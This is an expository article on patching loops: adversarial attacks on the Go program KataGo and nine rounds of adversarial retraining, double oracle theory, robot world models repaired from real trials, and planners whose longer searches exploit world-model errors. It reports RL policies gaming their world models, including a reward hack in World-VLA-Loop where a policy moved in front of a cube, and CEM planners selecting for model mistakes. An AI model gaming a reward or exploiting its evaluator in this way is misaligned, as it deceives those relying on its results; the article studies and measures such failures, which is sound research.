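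In February 2024, the developer added positions from both of the attacks on the December version. By May, the gift attack's win rate had dropped from 91 percent to zero in 200 games, and the cyclic attack's from 65 to 3 percent. The large-ring attack, which came next, needed the least extra training of the four and did best against heavy search, although the May 2024 version had received 4.7 times as much training on attack positions as the version of a year earlier. Luck may partly explain why it needed so little extra training. It and the December cyclic attack both built on the adversary from May 2023, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that the December attack had happened on a narrow strategy that was hard to improve. Still, nothing in the table suggests that KataGo was running out of weaknesses.

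### The nine-round experiment

KataGo's developers wanted a strong Go program and spent little of its training on defence. Tseng and colleagues put defence first and asked whether enough rounds would use up the possible attacks. They started from the unrepaired KataGo of June 2022 and the original cyclic adversary. Each round had two steps:

1. They trained the victim further, with 18 percent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They stopped when its win rate levelled off.
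2. They froze the new victim and trained the adversary against it, first with very little search and then with more. They stopped when the adversary won most games at a chosen search level or had used up its compute.

Using 256 visits, each victim soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the adversary it had trained on. With modest search, it typically beat all the earlier adversaries too. Games against those earlier adversaries stayed in its training data, which probably kept it from forgetting how to beat them. But it rarely reached a 100 percent win rate, even though its opponents played badly by ordinary standards. It also remained vulnerable when it searched very little.

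The last column of this table shows the most search that each adversary faced during training.

| Round | Defence (GPU-days) | Attack (GPU-days) | Victim's visits by the end of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

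Up to round 5, the defence seems to be winning. The first adversary reached 1,024 visits in 238 GPU-days, while the fifth used 862 GPU-days and reached only 32 visits. The researchers' own choices explain some of this. They think a badly chosen training schedule wasted about 420 GPU-days in round 4, and from round 6 they no longer expected to reach high visit counts and planned shorter runs. Still, the adversaries of rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against their own victims. A team that had agreed to stop at the first failed attack would have declared the Go program robust after round 5.

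The ninth adversary showed that this would have been a mistake. It beat the final victim in 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536, and training it took 26 percent of the compute used to train the victim. It also beat every earlier victim, including those of rounds 5, 6 and 8. Tseng and colleagues conclude that those victims were probably no more robust than the last one, and that the adversaries sent against them had got stuck on poor strategies. The search had stalled while there were still exploits to find, as it had during the 270 million games without a new strategy before box surfing.

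The researchers then trained two more adversaries against the final victim without letting them practise on the intermediate ones. The first started from an early adversary that had not yet discovered rings. With less than 5 percent of the victim's compute, it won 81 percent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096 visits. The project's web page *Iterated adversarial training* describes one of its games. The adversary gets the victim to link its stones with "bamboo joints", pairs of stones with a gap between them that are normally very hard to cut. It spends over 100 moves surrounding the resulting ring, leaving many of its own stones open to immediate capture, and then threatens to cut the joints. The victim defends a joint when it should capture stones instead, and loses the ring.

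The second new adversary won 91 percent of games at 512 visits and 5 percent at 4,096. It begins by passing several times, which works only because a default setting keeps KataGo from passing in reply and winning at once. Changing that setting defeats it, but the researchers expect they would have found a different adversary if they had trained with the other setting.

The experiment ended when the compute budget ran out. Nobody trained a tenth victim against the ninth adversary, so the patching did not terminate in any of the three senses.

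### One mistake or many

Almost all the attacks that worked reliably were versions of the cyclic attack. The adversaries varied the size of the ring, its place on the board and the stones inside it. A person who knows how to beat one cyclic attack almost certainly knows how to beat the others, because the defence is always to capture the group inside the ring in time. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur can do this virtually every time.

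People can also carry out the attacks. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on both research teams, learned the cyclic attack from game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot, even after giving it a nine-stone head start.

The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo had one or two bugs that some extra training could fix, or a huge number of errors that would allow new exploits forever. The later experiments suggest that the answer depends on how the bugs are counted. A person would count one main bug and a few minor ones, but the network had to learn a long list of separate fixes, because training on one kind of ring did not teach it about rings in general. Networks that were patched separately also shared some of the same gaps. The ninth adversary, which had trained only against the experiment's own victims, won 36 percent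 of games against the official December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits.

The weakness might have come from KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer suspected that the network had learned a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this explanation by training a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program won two of three games against professionals. At 65,536 visits, where they estimate that it was superhuman, it lost 78 percent of games to a retrained cyclic adversary. The original adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits.

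So convolution is not the cause, although a deeper transformer might do better. Of the remaining explanations, the researchers most suspect self-play. A program that practises only against itself rarely meets an opponent that builds rings on purpose, so little in its training teaches it to judge them.

### Did the attacks become too expensive?

Wang and colleagues saw some reason for optimism in KataGo's first repair, because the retrained adversary needed more compute for each percentage point of wins than the original had needed against an unrepaired network. They thought it plausible that with much more training of this kind, KataGo "could become computationally infeasible to exploit." Patching would then end in the second sense, because exploits would remain but no planner with a realistic amount of compute would find them.

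The nine-round experiment partly supports this. Neither of the two new adversaries had much success against the final victim at 4,096 visits, where the original adversary had beaten the unrepaired KataGo almost every time. But at 256 visits, the first of them started winning earlier in training than the original had. The patches therefore made KataGo harder to beat when it searches heavily but did little to protect it when it searches less. Even the improvement under heavy search is uncertain, because progress in this kind of training is hard to predict. The original adversary had improved little for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that also worked against heavy search.

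Defence also took much less compute than attack. The nine defences took 282 GPU-days in total and the nine attacks took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues argue that a program might become fully robust if it could train against a large enough collection of attacks, and that the bottleneck is the compute needed to find them. If an attack had taken no more compute than a defence, the same total would have covered about 86 rounds. Nobody knows whether 86 would be enough. The number needed depends on how much each patch protects against, and in this experiment a patch protected against little beyond the attacks it was trained on.

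An arms race can also continue because a patch that adds code gives attackers something new to attack. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes eight generations in which AI coding agents wrote attacks on the software of a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot, while other agents wrote defences. In generations 5 and 6 of the humanoid run, the attackers began to target the new defence itself. There was only one run for each machine, so this may not be typical.

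### The double oracle method

Game theory has a version of this arms race that is certain to end. McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (2003), introduced the double oracle method to plan a robot's route past hidden sensors. One player chooses the route, the other places the sensors, and whatever one gains the other loses. Each player keeps a list of strategies, which starts with a single entry. Every round then goes as follows:

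1. Find the best way for each player to mix the strategies on its list, given that the opponent can use only its own list. Neither player can then gain by switching to another listed strategy. This is an equilibrium of the small game.
2. For each player, search *all* possible strategies for the best response to the opponent's mix. The procedure that does this is the "oracle".
3. Add any new best responses to the lists and repeat. If both were already there, stop.

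When the method stops, neither player has a better reply anywhere in the full game, so both mixes are unexploitable. Like the five-route loop, it has to stop because each unfinished round adds a new strategy and a finite game has finitely many. *CAP-DO* (2026) states that the number of additions cannot exceed the number of strategies missing from the two lists at the start. Mistake bounds in learning theory use the same kind of counting.

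The limit is often far higher than the number of rounds needed. McMahan and colleagues needed between 14 and 47 rounds on maps with up to 328 possible sensor placements. In each round, the method also gives upper and lower bounds on the result of perfect play, so they could stop early with a known maximum error.

For Go, the limit is too large to be useful. Wang and colleagues put the number of possible positions at about 10¹⁷². A complete strategy specifies a move for every position a player might face, so even with only two moves per position, there would be roughly 2 to the power of 10¹⁷² strategies.

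The real number of rounds could still be small, but there is no general guarantee. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) constructs games with short descriptions in which the method takes extremely long. In one, two players simultaneously pick whole numbers from 0 to *n* − 1. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The best choice is *n* − 1, since nothing beats it.

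Suppose both lists start with 0. The best response to 0 is 1, because it wins 2 points and any larger number wins only 1. Once 1 is on both lists, the best response is 2, and then 3. The method adds the numbers in order, so it needs *n* − 1 additions to reach the highest. If the players write their numbers with *k* binary digits, then *n* = 2ᵏ. Ten digits lead to 1,023 additions and twenty to more than a million, although the description of the game only doubles in length.

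A tolerance doesn't help here, because the best response wins the full 2 points every time until the last addition. Someone who watched only how badly each new strategy beat the last one could not tell round 10 from round 1,000. Similarly, a new adversary's 59 percent win rate against KataGo reveals little about how many more adversaries there are to find.

In other games, allowing a tolerance greatly reduces the number of rounds. Zhang and Sandholm also describe a game in which one player tries to guess the other's string of *k* binary digits. An exact solution again takes exponentially many rounds, because the player hiding the string must randomize over all 2ᵏ possibilities. But after 2*t* rounds the error is about 1/*t*, so reaching a tolerance of 1 percent takes around 200 rounds, whatever the length of the string.

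None of these games is Go, where players take turns and see the whole board. The construction most like Go in structure is slow only if the method breaks ties in the worst possible way, and the proof fails if the method adds only strategies that bring a real improvement. Go could be one of the easy cases. The lower bounds show only that the method can take too long to finish in practice on a finite game, and nobody has shown that it would finish in a practical amount of time on Go.

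### What the guarantee leaves out

The double oracle proof also assumes that the oracle always finds the best response. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) states this assumption explicitly and says that even with it, bounding the number of rounds in general games is "challenging". In Go, the oracle is a training run that may get stuck before it finds the best response. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) notes that with an approximate oracle, the method ends only in an approximate equilibrium. The weak attacks in rounds 5, 6 and 8 show how far that could be from an exact equilibrium.

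The nine-round experiment also differed from double oracle in that each adversary trained against the latest victim alone, whereas double oracle responds to a mix of all the strategies on the opponent's list. Zhang and Sandholm point out that players who respond only to their opponent's last strategy usually never converge, as in rock-paper-scissors. That doesn't seem to have been the problem here, since later victims kept beating earlier adversaries. The defence failed because each patch had to change a single network, which never learned a general defence, while double oracle adds each new strategy to its list exactly.

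Both research teams suggest that methods descended from double oracle might make Go programs more robust. The best known is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which trains each new strategy by reinforcement learning and adds it to a list of the old ones. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) gives each new strategy the weight it would have earned if it had been on the list from the start. The paper tests this on games such as small versions of poker. It proves that, under certain conditions, the players' mixes of strategies become harder and harder to exploit with strategies already on the lists, but the proof does not cover attacks that nobody has found yet.

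The finite limit starts to matter on a small enough board. Tseng and colleagues tested their adversaries on boards from 7×7 to the standard 19×19, and the cyclic and gift attacks won no games on boards smaller than 11×11. KataGo's developer considers 8×8 Go tentatively solved, meaning that the program has found most of the best opening lines. Small boards have so few positions that KataGo can get close to perfect play through ordinary training, which leaves an adversary little to exploit.

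## Robots trained in learned simulators that are repaired from real trials

Patching loops in robotics stay short because each real trial takes work. Someone has to run the plan on the robot, watch what happens and put the objects back in place, whereas a finished game of Go already shows whether an attack worked. Several groups published robotics patching loops in 2026, and most of them made only one or two repairs.

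### Correcting a model, hiding its errors or avoiding them

Between 2004 and 2006, Josh Bongard and Hod Lipson of Cornell University developed robots that alternated between testing an action and revising a model of their own body. With Victor Zykov, they built a four-legged robot that started without a description of how its parts fitted together. The robot made a movement and recorded how its body tilted. A search program then produced 15 candidate models that fitted the recording and looked for a new movement for which the models' predictions differed most. The robot made that movement, and the cycle repeated. After 16 movements, the researchers used the most accurate model to search for a way for the robot to walk.

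In 13 of 30 runs, the final model had the limbs in the right arrangement. Two versions that chose movements at random got the arrangement right in 7 and 8 runs. After the robot lost part of a leg, its estimates of the remaining length were off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with about 5 cm for random movements. The robot also found a new gait.

The robot chose its 16 test movements to tell the candidate models apart, whether or not they were useful for walking. It searched for a gait only after those movements, so a gait that exploited the final model would have failed on the floor without leading to a repair. The real gaits differed somewhat from the predicted ones, which the team attributed mainly to friction and to symmetrical postures, where tiny differences determine how the robot moves next.

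*Fast Damage Recovery in Robotics with the T-Resilience Algorithm* (2013) reports that an earlier version of the approach, in which the robot itself was simulated, needed 600 to 1,500 tests to identify the model consistently. Preliminary work by others on a humanoid robot suggested that thousands of tests would be needed for only eight parameters. The paper also notes that a self-model can't capture every detail of slippage and friction, and more tests don't help with an error that the model has no means of correcting.

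In the 1990s, Nick Jakobi of the University of Sussex had taken a different approach, which he called minimal simulations. He modelled only the few features of the world that a task depended on and varied everything else at random from trial to trial. A controller that relied on a randomised feature did well in some trials and badly in others, so evolution favoured controllers that ignored it. Although the simulation was crude, one evolved controller steered a small, real wheeled robot through a T-shaped maze, turning towards the side where a light had shone. This method needs no patching loop, but the designer has to know in advance which features to randomise.

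*Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) introduces the transferability approach, which leaves the simulator's errors in place. It uses real trials to learn where the simulator is accurate, so that the search can keep to behaviours that also work on the robot.

### Grasps that narrowly miss

Many recent world models in robotics are video generators. They take camera images and a sequence of robot actions and produce the video that should follow. Researchers use them to train vision-language-action models, policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

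World models trained on robot recordings often show a successful grasp when the real gripper would narrowly miss, as Liu, Bai and colleagues found in *World-VLA-Loop* (2026). Most of these recordings show tasks going well, so the models learn little about small mistakes. A policy that is still learning makes such mistakes constantly, and the world model rewards them as successes.

Liu and colleagues therefore collected near-successes, attempts that almost reach the goal but fail because the gripper is slightly out of position. In a physics simulator, they produced failures by adding small errors to the positions that a simple controller used, and also recorded a policy's own mistakes. This gave them 35,000 recordings of successes and failures from 23 tasks. For each new task, they added roughly 50 successes and 50 failures. On the real robot, a person steered the arm in some of these attempts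 and the policy controlled it in others.

The world model learned to predict both the video and whether the attempt had succeeded. In a real-robot test, the predicted video ended with the right outcome in 90 percent of cases. Without near-successes in the training data, the figure was 54 percent.

Each round of the loop had four steps:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained world model on the recordings for the task.
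2. Train the policy inside the world model by reinforcement learning.
3. Run the new policy on the real robot and add its successes and near-successes to the recordings.
4. Go back to the pretrained world model and the original policy, and repeat with the larger set of recordings.

| Real task | Original policy | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a plate | 13.3% | 36.7% | 50.0% |
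| Push a cube into a dustpan | 26.7% | 40.0% | 53.3% |

Success rates on the two tasks rose by 23.4 and 13.3 percentage points after one round, and by 36.7 and 26.6 points in total after two. The second policy didn't build on the first, so the better world model is the most likely reason for its higher scores. But the gain from the second round is uncertain. The first two columns come from 30 attempts per task. If the last one does too, the robot succeeded in 12 of 60 attempts at the start, 23 after one round and 31 after two. Two equally good policies would differ by at least 8 successes about one time in seven.

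The first round also produced an exploit, which Liu and colleagues call reward hacking. The policy learned to move in front of the cube because the world model mispredicted the outcome of that movement. After they added the policy's real attempts to the recordings, the next policy positioned the gripper more precisely.

They describe this exploit from examples of the robot's behaviour, much as researchers in digital evolution discovered theirs by watching videos. They don't say how many exploits there were in either round. The second policy still failed in nearly half of its attempts, and the success rate doesn't show whether those failures came from new exploits or just from a lack of skill.

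Liu and colleagues tested the world model's predictions on recorded actions. For the cube, its prediction of whether an attempt succeeded was correct in 78 percent of 50 cases. But training steers the policy towards actions that the model wrongly predicts will succeed, so these errors may be more common during training than in this test.

More rounds would have taken a lot of time and compute. Fine-tuning the world model for one task takes about 4 hours on eight H100 chips, and training the policy takes another 25 to 35 hours, not counting the time spent running the robot.

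### How much of the gain comes from the repair

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repaired their world model once and measured how much the repair contributed. They first trained the model on 1,500 recordings of the original policy and trained the policy inside it. They then recorded 1,000 attempts by the improved policy and used them to refine the model. Their main tests used LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, so a physics simulator served as the ground truth.

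Average success over four groups of tasks rose from 40.5 to 69.5 percent for a policy that started with one demonstration per task, and from 88.1 to 96.0 percent for a policy that started with the full set of demonstrations.

Part of the gain came from shorter imagined trials. A video model predicts each new stretch of video partly from its own earlier predictions, so errors build up. Jiang and colleagues used recorded images for the early part of some trials and started the model's predictions close to the point where the original policy tended to fail, so the model had to predict only the decisive part of the task.

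They tested the two changes separately on two of the four groups, using the policy with one demonstration per task.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original policy | 50.0% |
| No repair, 1,500 recordings of the original policy | 75.8% |
| No repair, 2,500 recordings of the original policy | 77.5% |
| Repair, but all imagined trials start at the beginning | 79.7% |
| Repair and shorter imagined trials | 82.5% |

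The best comparison for the repair is the version with 2,500 recordings, because it used the same amount of data. Replacing 1,000 recordings of the original policy with 1,000 of the improved one added 5.0 points. Shortening the trials added 2.8. The full method gained 32.5 points over the original policy, so the repair accounts for about 15 percent of the gain and the shorter trials for about 9 percent. These shares are approximate, because nobody tested a version without either change and the two effects may overlap. Still, most of the gain came from training in an unrepaired model.

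The full method raised average success on real robots from 51.1 to 80.0 percent with one arm and from 15.5 to 28.9 percent with a less precise arm. Jiang and colleagues didn't break these gains down by cause.

Before the repair, the policy's success inside the world model could keep rising while its success in the test environment lagged behind, as one would expect if the policy was exploiting the model. After the repair, the two moved closer together.

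The gap between predicted and real success is a better measure of remaining exploits than real success alone. Suppose two policies each succeed in half of their real attempts, but one world model predicted 90 percent success and the other 55 percent. The first model overestimates its policy by 40 points and the second by only 5, but a table of real success rates would show no difference. A full record would give the gap after every repair. The plot covers only one repair, so it can't show whether the gap would have grown again with more training. *DexWAC* (2026), a study of robot hands, suggests that it might, because a model trained on only 50 recordings per task can't cover every kind of contact, and the policy may increasingly exploit the model's errors as training continues.

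### Human judgement and automatic detection

The repair method of Bhamidipaty and colleagues, RENEW, needs no new trials. A judge looks at two imagined outcomes and picks the more realistic one. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 to a step that passes through a wall and 0.1 to a step that stops at it. The method turns these into a prediction of which one the judge will prefer:

P(judge prefers the stop) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1.

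If the judge prefers the stop, training adjusts the model to increase this number, which makes stopping at the wall more probable and passing through it less probable. For longer sequences, the method multiplies the probabilities of the steps in each sequence and compares the products.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues used 1,600 comparisons over three rounds, mostly from situations where three versions of the model disagreed. In mazes of four sizes, the share of moves that the model predicted correctly rose from 84–88 percent to 94–97 percent. With comparisons from randomly chosen situations, it rose to 90–93 percent. The judge was a program with access to the true maze, so the results don't show how well the method works when human judges make mistakes.

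Unlike success rates, these figures measure the model's errors directly. But Bhamidipaty and colleagues don't report whether a planner could still find exploits in the repaired mazes, and one faulty wall can open a shortcut. A 10×10 maze has at most 400 combinations of position and move, so at the 97.2 percent accuracy they reached for that size, up to 11 would still be wrong.

Targeting the comparisons may also work less well for robots, whose positions vary continuously. In two simple control tasks with continuous positions, random selection gave lower errors when the comparisons allowed 1,562 training steps, and targeted selection did better only when they allowed 223.

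Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, leave the world model unrepaired and reduce the reward for suspicious predictions, which resembles the older transferability approach. Their detector gives each short stretch of imagined video a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for less reliable predictions. If H is the average score and R the original reward, the policy receives

R′ = (1 − αH)R,

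where α sets the strength of the penalty. To test the detector, people labelled 50 clips and marked 18 of them as hallucinated, meaning that the video departed from what would really happen. When the researchers paired a hallucinated clip with a sound one, the detector gave the hallucinated clip the higher score in 94 percent of pairs.

With α = 0.3, average success on three groups of LIBERO tasks rose from 48.7 to 63.7 percent. Training without the detector reached 60.9 percent, so the detector added 2.8 points. In one group, the detector lowered success from 64.0 to 61.6 percent, although a stronger penalty of α = 1 raised it to 66.2. On a real robot, success was 67.5 percent for the original policy, 72.5 after training without the detector and 80.0 with it. Each method had 40 attempts, so the detector added three successes.

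An exploit can also survive the penalty. With α = 0.3, an imagined success with the worst possible score still gets a reward of 0.7. A realistic plan that works six times in ten averages only 0.6, even if the detector finds nothing wrong with it, so training would favour the false success. Setting α to 1 would remove that reward, but it would also penalize useful trials more heavily for harmless visual flaws. Even then, the policy could gain from false successes that the detector misses, and a test on 50 clips doesn't show how many such successes a long search would find.

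### Loops with more repairs

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, designed a loop that can run for any number of rounds. Each round adds new real attempts to all the earlier ones. The world model keeps training on its original data as well, so that it doesn't overfit to the new attempts. On real tasks such as stacking blocks and wiping a whiteboard, success rose by 39.2 points over the original policy. Training on imagined trials accounts for 11.6 of those points. The policy also learned directly from its real successes, which probably explains most of the rest.

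*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) adapted this loop and ran two rounds with each of two world models. In every round, each model generated 3,000 imagined trials, and filters kept those that made progress on the task and matched the robot's actions. The number that passed fell from 553 in the first round to 365 in the second with the better model, and from 452 to 323 with the other. More trials would be expected to pass if the repairs had made the models steadily more reliable. The drop is weak evidence that the models were getting worse at predicting the new policy, because the filters also reject trials in which the policy fails to make progress.

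*Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most continuous repair. For 8 hours, one robot practised a task while 40 chips searched for better actions inside the world model. Throughout, the system updated the model with the robot's latest attempts. Each new search started with the newest version of the model, without waiting for further updates.

One of the robot's tasks was to throw a ball into a bucket. At the start, it landed 23 of 90 throws (25.6 percent). After 8 hours of training with a frozen world model, it landed 24. With a repeatedly updated model, it landed 36. Almost all of the improvement therefore depended on the repairs, whereas in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues most of the improvement came before any repair. The difference was smaller when the robot pulled wooden blocks from a tower. It succeeded in 97 of 150 attempts with the frozen model and 104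 with the updated one.

Throwing success was still rising when training stopped, from 33.3 percent after 6 hours to 40.0 percent after 8. The loop ended because it ran out of time, as did Liu and colleagues' loop after two rounds.

To measure how the repairs changed the model's predictions, Luo and colleagues also replayed the robot's actions from 64 recorded attempts at tabletop curling, a game of sliding stones towards a target. The average error per pixel was 19.5 in the frozen model and 13.0 in the updated one. In one attempt, the frozen model moved a stone from the centre of the target to the edge after the real stone had stopped, which would have changed the score. The updated model kept it in place. However, the updated model had trained on these 64 attempts, so its predictions for new ones may be less accurate.

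They also checked for false successes by using the updated model to replay eight failed attempts to pull out a block, five times each. The program that judges the outcome reported no success in the 40 replays. But with only eight separate failures, even a perfect result is compatible with a false-success rate of up to about 30 percent. The replays also used actions that the robot had already tried. To count the remaining exploits, someone would have to run the updated model's highest-rated plans on the robot after each repair and see how many fail.

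## Planners that search longer and end with worse plans

In the robotics loops, the world model and the policy both changed from round to round, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from searching harder. Tian and colleagues kept the world model fixed and varied only the search. They ran a standard planner and, after every iteration, executed its current plan in the simulator. This tests whether a model good enough for a short search is still good enough for a long one.

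### Planning towards a picture

Their main test used a latent world model, which predicts a compressed description of a future image instead of the image itself. Zhou, Pan and colleagues built this model in *DINO-WM* (2024) on top of a pretrained network that turns each of 196 patches of a camera image into 384 numbers. The numbers from all the patches form the latent state. The model takes the current state and the next five actions and predicts the latent state five steps later.

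The user sets the task by supplying a picture of the goal. If ẑ is the predicted latent state at the end of a plan and *z* is the latent state of the goal picture, the plan's predicted cost is

ĉ = ‖ẑ − z‖²,

the squared distance between the two. A low cost should mean that the scene will end up looking like the goal.

In the Wall task, an agent has to get from one room to another through a door. A plan consists of 25 actions, and the planner looks for a good one with the cross-entropy method (CEM):

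1. Draw 300 action sequences at random from a bell-shaped distribution, which is broad at first.
2. Use the world model to predict where each sequence leads, and calculate its cost.
3. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Refit the distribution to those 30, so that its centre is their average and its width matches their spread.
5. Draw 300 new sequences from the refitted distribution and repeat.

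If the 30 sequences kept include some that the model scores too highly, the next 300 will resemble them. When the iterations run out, the planner returns the centre of the distribution as its plan.

### Lower predicted cost, fewer solved problems

CEM's plans solved 56 percent of 148 Wall problems after 11 iterations, 39 percent after 30, and only 28 percent after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost, which Tian and colleagues calculated from the image the agent actually reached, began to rise after iteration 11. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) had reported the same divergence in a simulated running robot, and it also occurs when people optimize against learned reward models.

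Tian and colleagues defined the adversarial rate as the share of problems solved at some iteration that the final plan fails to solve. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems at some iteration, but its final plans failed on 64 of them, a rate of 52 percent.

The table gives the rate for thirteen combinations of task, model and planner. LeWM and JEPA-WM are two other latent world models. MPPI is a planner that averages all its samples, giving better ones more weight.

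| Task | World model | CEM | MPPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | 52% (64 of 122) | 68% (75 of 111) |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | 14% (15 of 104) | 32% (35 of 110) |
| Reacher (move a jointed arm) | LeWM | 47% (64 of 137) | – |
| Cube (move a cube with a robot arm) | LeWM | 16% (25 of 152) | 17% (25 of 151) |
| TwoRoom (go through a door) | LeWM | 7% (12 of 165) | 7% (13 of 185) |
| Push-T (push a T-shaped block) | LeWM | 8% (15 of 178) | – |
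| Push-T | JEPA-WM | 6% (3 of 48) | – |
| Push-T | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 46) | – |
| PointMaze (steer a ball through a maze) | DINO-WM | 0% (0 of 50) | – |

Six of the thirteen lost 8 percent or less, and two of those lost nothing. DINO-WM produced both the worst and the best results, so the effect depends heavily on the task and its training data.

The measure probably overstates the problem a little. The planner gets 30 chances to solve each problem, so a plan near the threshold for success will sometimes count as solved and then lost. That could explain some of the low rates, but not the steady decline on Wall from 56 to 28 percent.

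### When more search helps

More search helped on Wall for 11 iterations before the decline began. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) compared a search with 5 rounds of 64 samples to one with 30 rounds of 300. With JEPA-WM, the larger search raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5 to 67.4 percent on Push-T and from 27.1 to 73.6 percent on Wall. Zhang and Li tested only these two sizes, so they could have missed a peak between them.

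The researchers also executed all the candidates from the last round. After the small search on Wall, the candidate with the lowest predicted cost succeeded in 29.9 percent of episodes and a random candidate in 3.9 percent. After the large search, those rates were 74.3 and 71.7 percent, because the candidates were so alike that the model's scores barely distinguished good ones from bad.

Tian and colleagues measured this loss of information on Wall with DINO-WM. At iteration 10, on average 85 percent of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44 percent did and the rest was model error, so from then on the planner was selecting largely for the model's mistakes.

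A planner's results depend on how it samples as well as how long it runs. CEM normally draws the five actions of each prediction step independently, so they partly cancel out and the planner rarely tries a long move in one direction. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) instead drew one action per step and repeated it five times. With the same models and number of samples, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. At least 74 of the original failures, about 55 percent, were therefore avoidable without repairing any model.

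On Push-T, the same change reduced successes from 52 to 34 out of 96 for a planner that executes its single best-scoring sample instead of an average. In a closer look at 24 of these tasks, 35 percent of the planner's five-step moves lay outside the range of the training data, and the typical true cost was four times the predicted cost. When CEM used repeated actions on the same tasks, under 1 percent of its moves lay outside that range, and the true and predicted costs were nearly equal. Averaging the best samples seems to protect CEM from some exploits that can affect a planner that executes a single sample.

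### Why the model's scores gave no warning

A good warning score would rate failing plans as more suspicious than sound ones. Tian and colleagues tested several such scores on problems that CEM had already solved at an earlier iteration. When a failing plan was paired with a sound one, the predicted cost identified the failing plan 51 percent of the time on Wall and 55 percent on Cube, hardly better than chance. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did slightly worse than chance. The best of the other novelty scores reached 56 percent on Wall and 63 percent on Cube.

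The scores fail because the planner has already selected for what they measure. It keeps plans whose predicted ending resembles the goal image, which is an ordinary scene like those the model saw in training. Sound plans and exploits therefore both end in predictions that look familiar. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had predicted endings as close to the training data as a real image is.

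Exploits are slightly easier to detect from the planned actions. On Wall, many exploits used larger actions than any in the training data, so Tian and colleagues tried clipping every action to the training range. The adversarial rate fell from 52 to 37 percent and success rose from 39 to 52 percent. On Cube, only 3 percent of actions were out of range before clipping, and the adversarial rate stayed at 16 percent. Those exploits combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts, so limiting individual actions can't prevent them.

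### Stopping early or correcting the data

The simplest fix is to stop searching before the plans get worse. When Tian and colleagues chose the stopping point using a separate set of problems, CEM solved 56 percent of the Wall problems. No single stopping point would have solved more, because different problems need different amounts of search. CEM found a working plan for 82 percent of the problems at some point in the search.

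The standard procedure for Wall already stops each search after 10 iterations and lets the agent plan again from wherever it ends up. CEM then solves 88 percent of the problems by its second plan. This works in a simulated room, where a wrong turn only wastes time, but it would be less useful where the first bad plan does lasting damage.

A second repair removes the cause. In the training images for Wall, the agent moves two units for every unit of action, but the position labels stored with the images record only one. The model learned from both and predicted that actions would move the agent only half as far as they do. Tian and colleagues corrected the labels and trained the model further, which raised success to 82 percent and cut the adversarial rate to 5 percent. The correction made the difference, since the same extra training with the old labels reached only 42 percent success, on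 a smaller set of 50 problems.

One patch removed most of the exploits because most of them came from one mistake in the labels. The model's error on held-out data had looked normal, so its training results hadn't revealed the mistake.

### Reading the actions back

The round-trip check works without finding the mistake. It uses a second, small network called an inverse-dynamics model, trained on real recordings, which takes two successive latent states and estimates what the agent did between them. During planning, this network estimates the actions from the world model's *predicted* states, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions don't match those estimates.

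The network can recover the total movement from the start and end states, but not each action. Moving one unit right five times leads to the same place as moving five units right at once and then waiting. In a test on TwoRoom, a network predicted the sum of five actions almost perfectly, but predicted the individual actions no better than their average would have. The check therefore compares only the sums. *ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) had earlier introduced a check on individual actions. When Tian and colleagues tried that version on Wall, the success rate was 64 percent, compared with 76 percent for the check on sums.

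Let *r* be the average squared mismatch between the planned sums and the sums the network reads back. The planner then minimizes

ĉ + λr,

where λ keeps the penalty on a scale comparable to the predicted cost. Suppose an exploit has a predicted cost of 1 and a mismatch of 6, while a sound plan has a cost of 3 and a mismatch of 1. Without the check, the planner picks the exploit. With λ = 1, the totals are 7 and 4, and it picks the sound plan. The check doesn't have to recognize the exploit. It only has to add more to the exploit's cost than the model's error took off.

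The next table compares the repairs on Wall. One of them penalizes plans on which five versions of the model disagree.

| Repair | Problems solved | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (30 iterations of CEM) | 39% | 52% |
| Clip actions to the training range | 52% | 37% |
| Stop early | 56% | – |
| Penalize disagreement among five models | 61% | – |
| Round-trip check | 76% | 10% |
| Correct the labels and retrain | 82% | 5% |

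The gap between the last two could be due to chance. The check also raised CEM's success on Cube from 64 to 79 percent and added at most 3.1 percent to the planning time.

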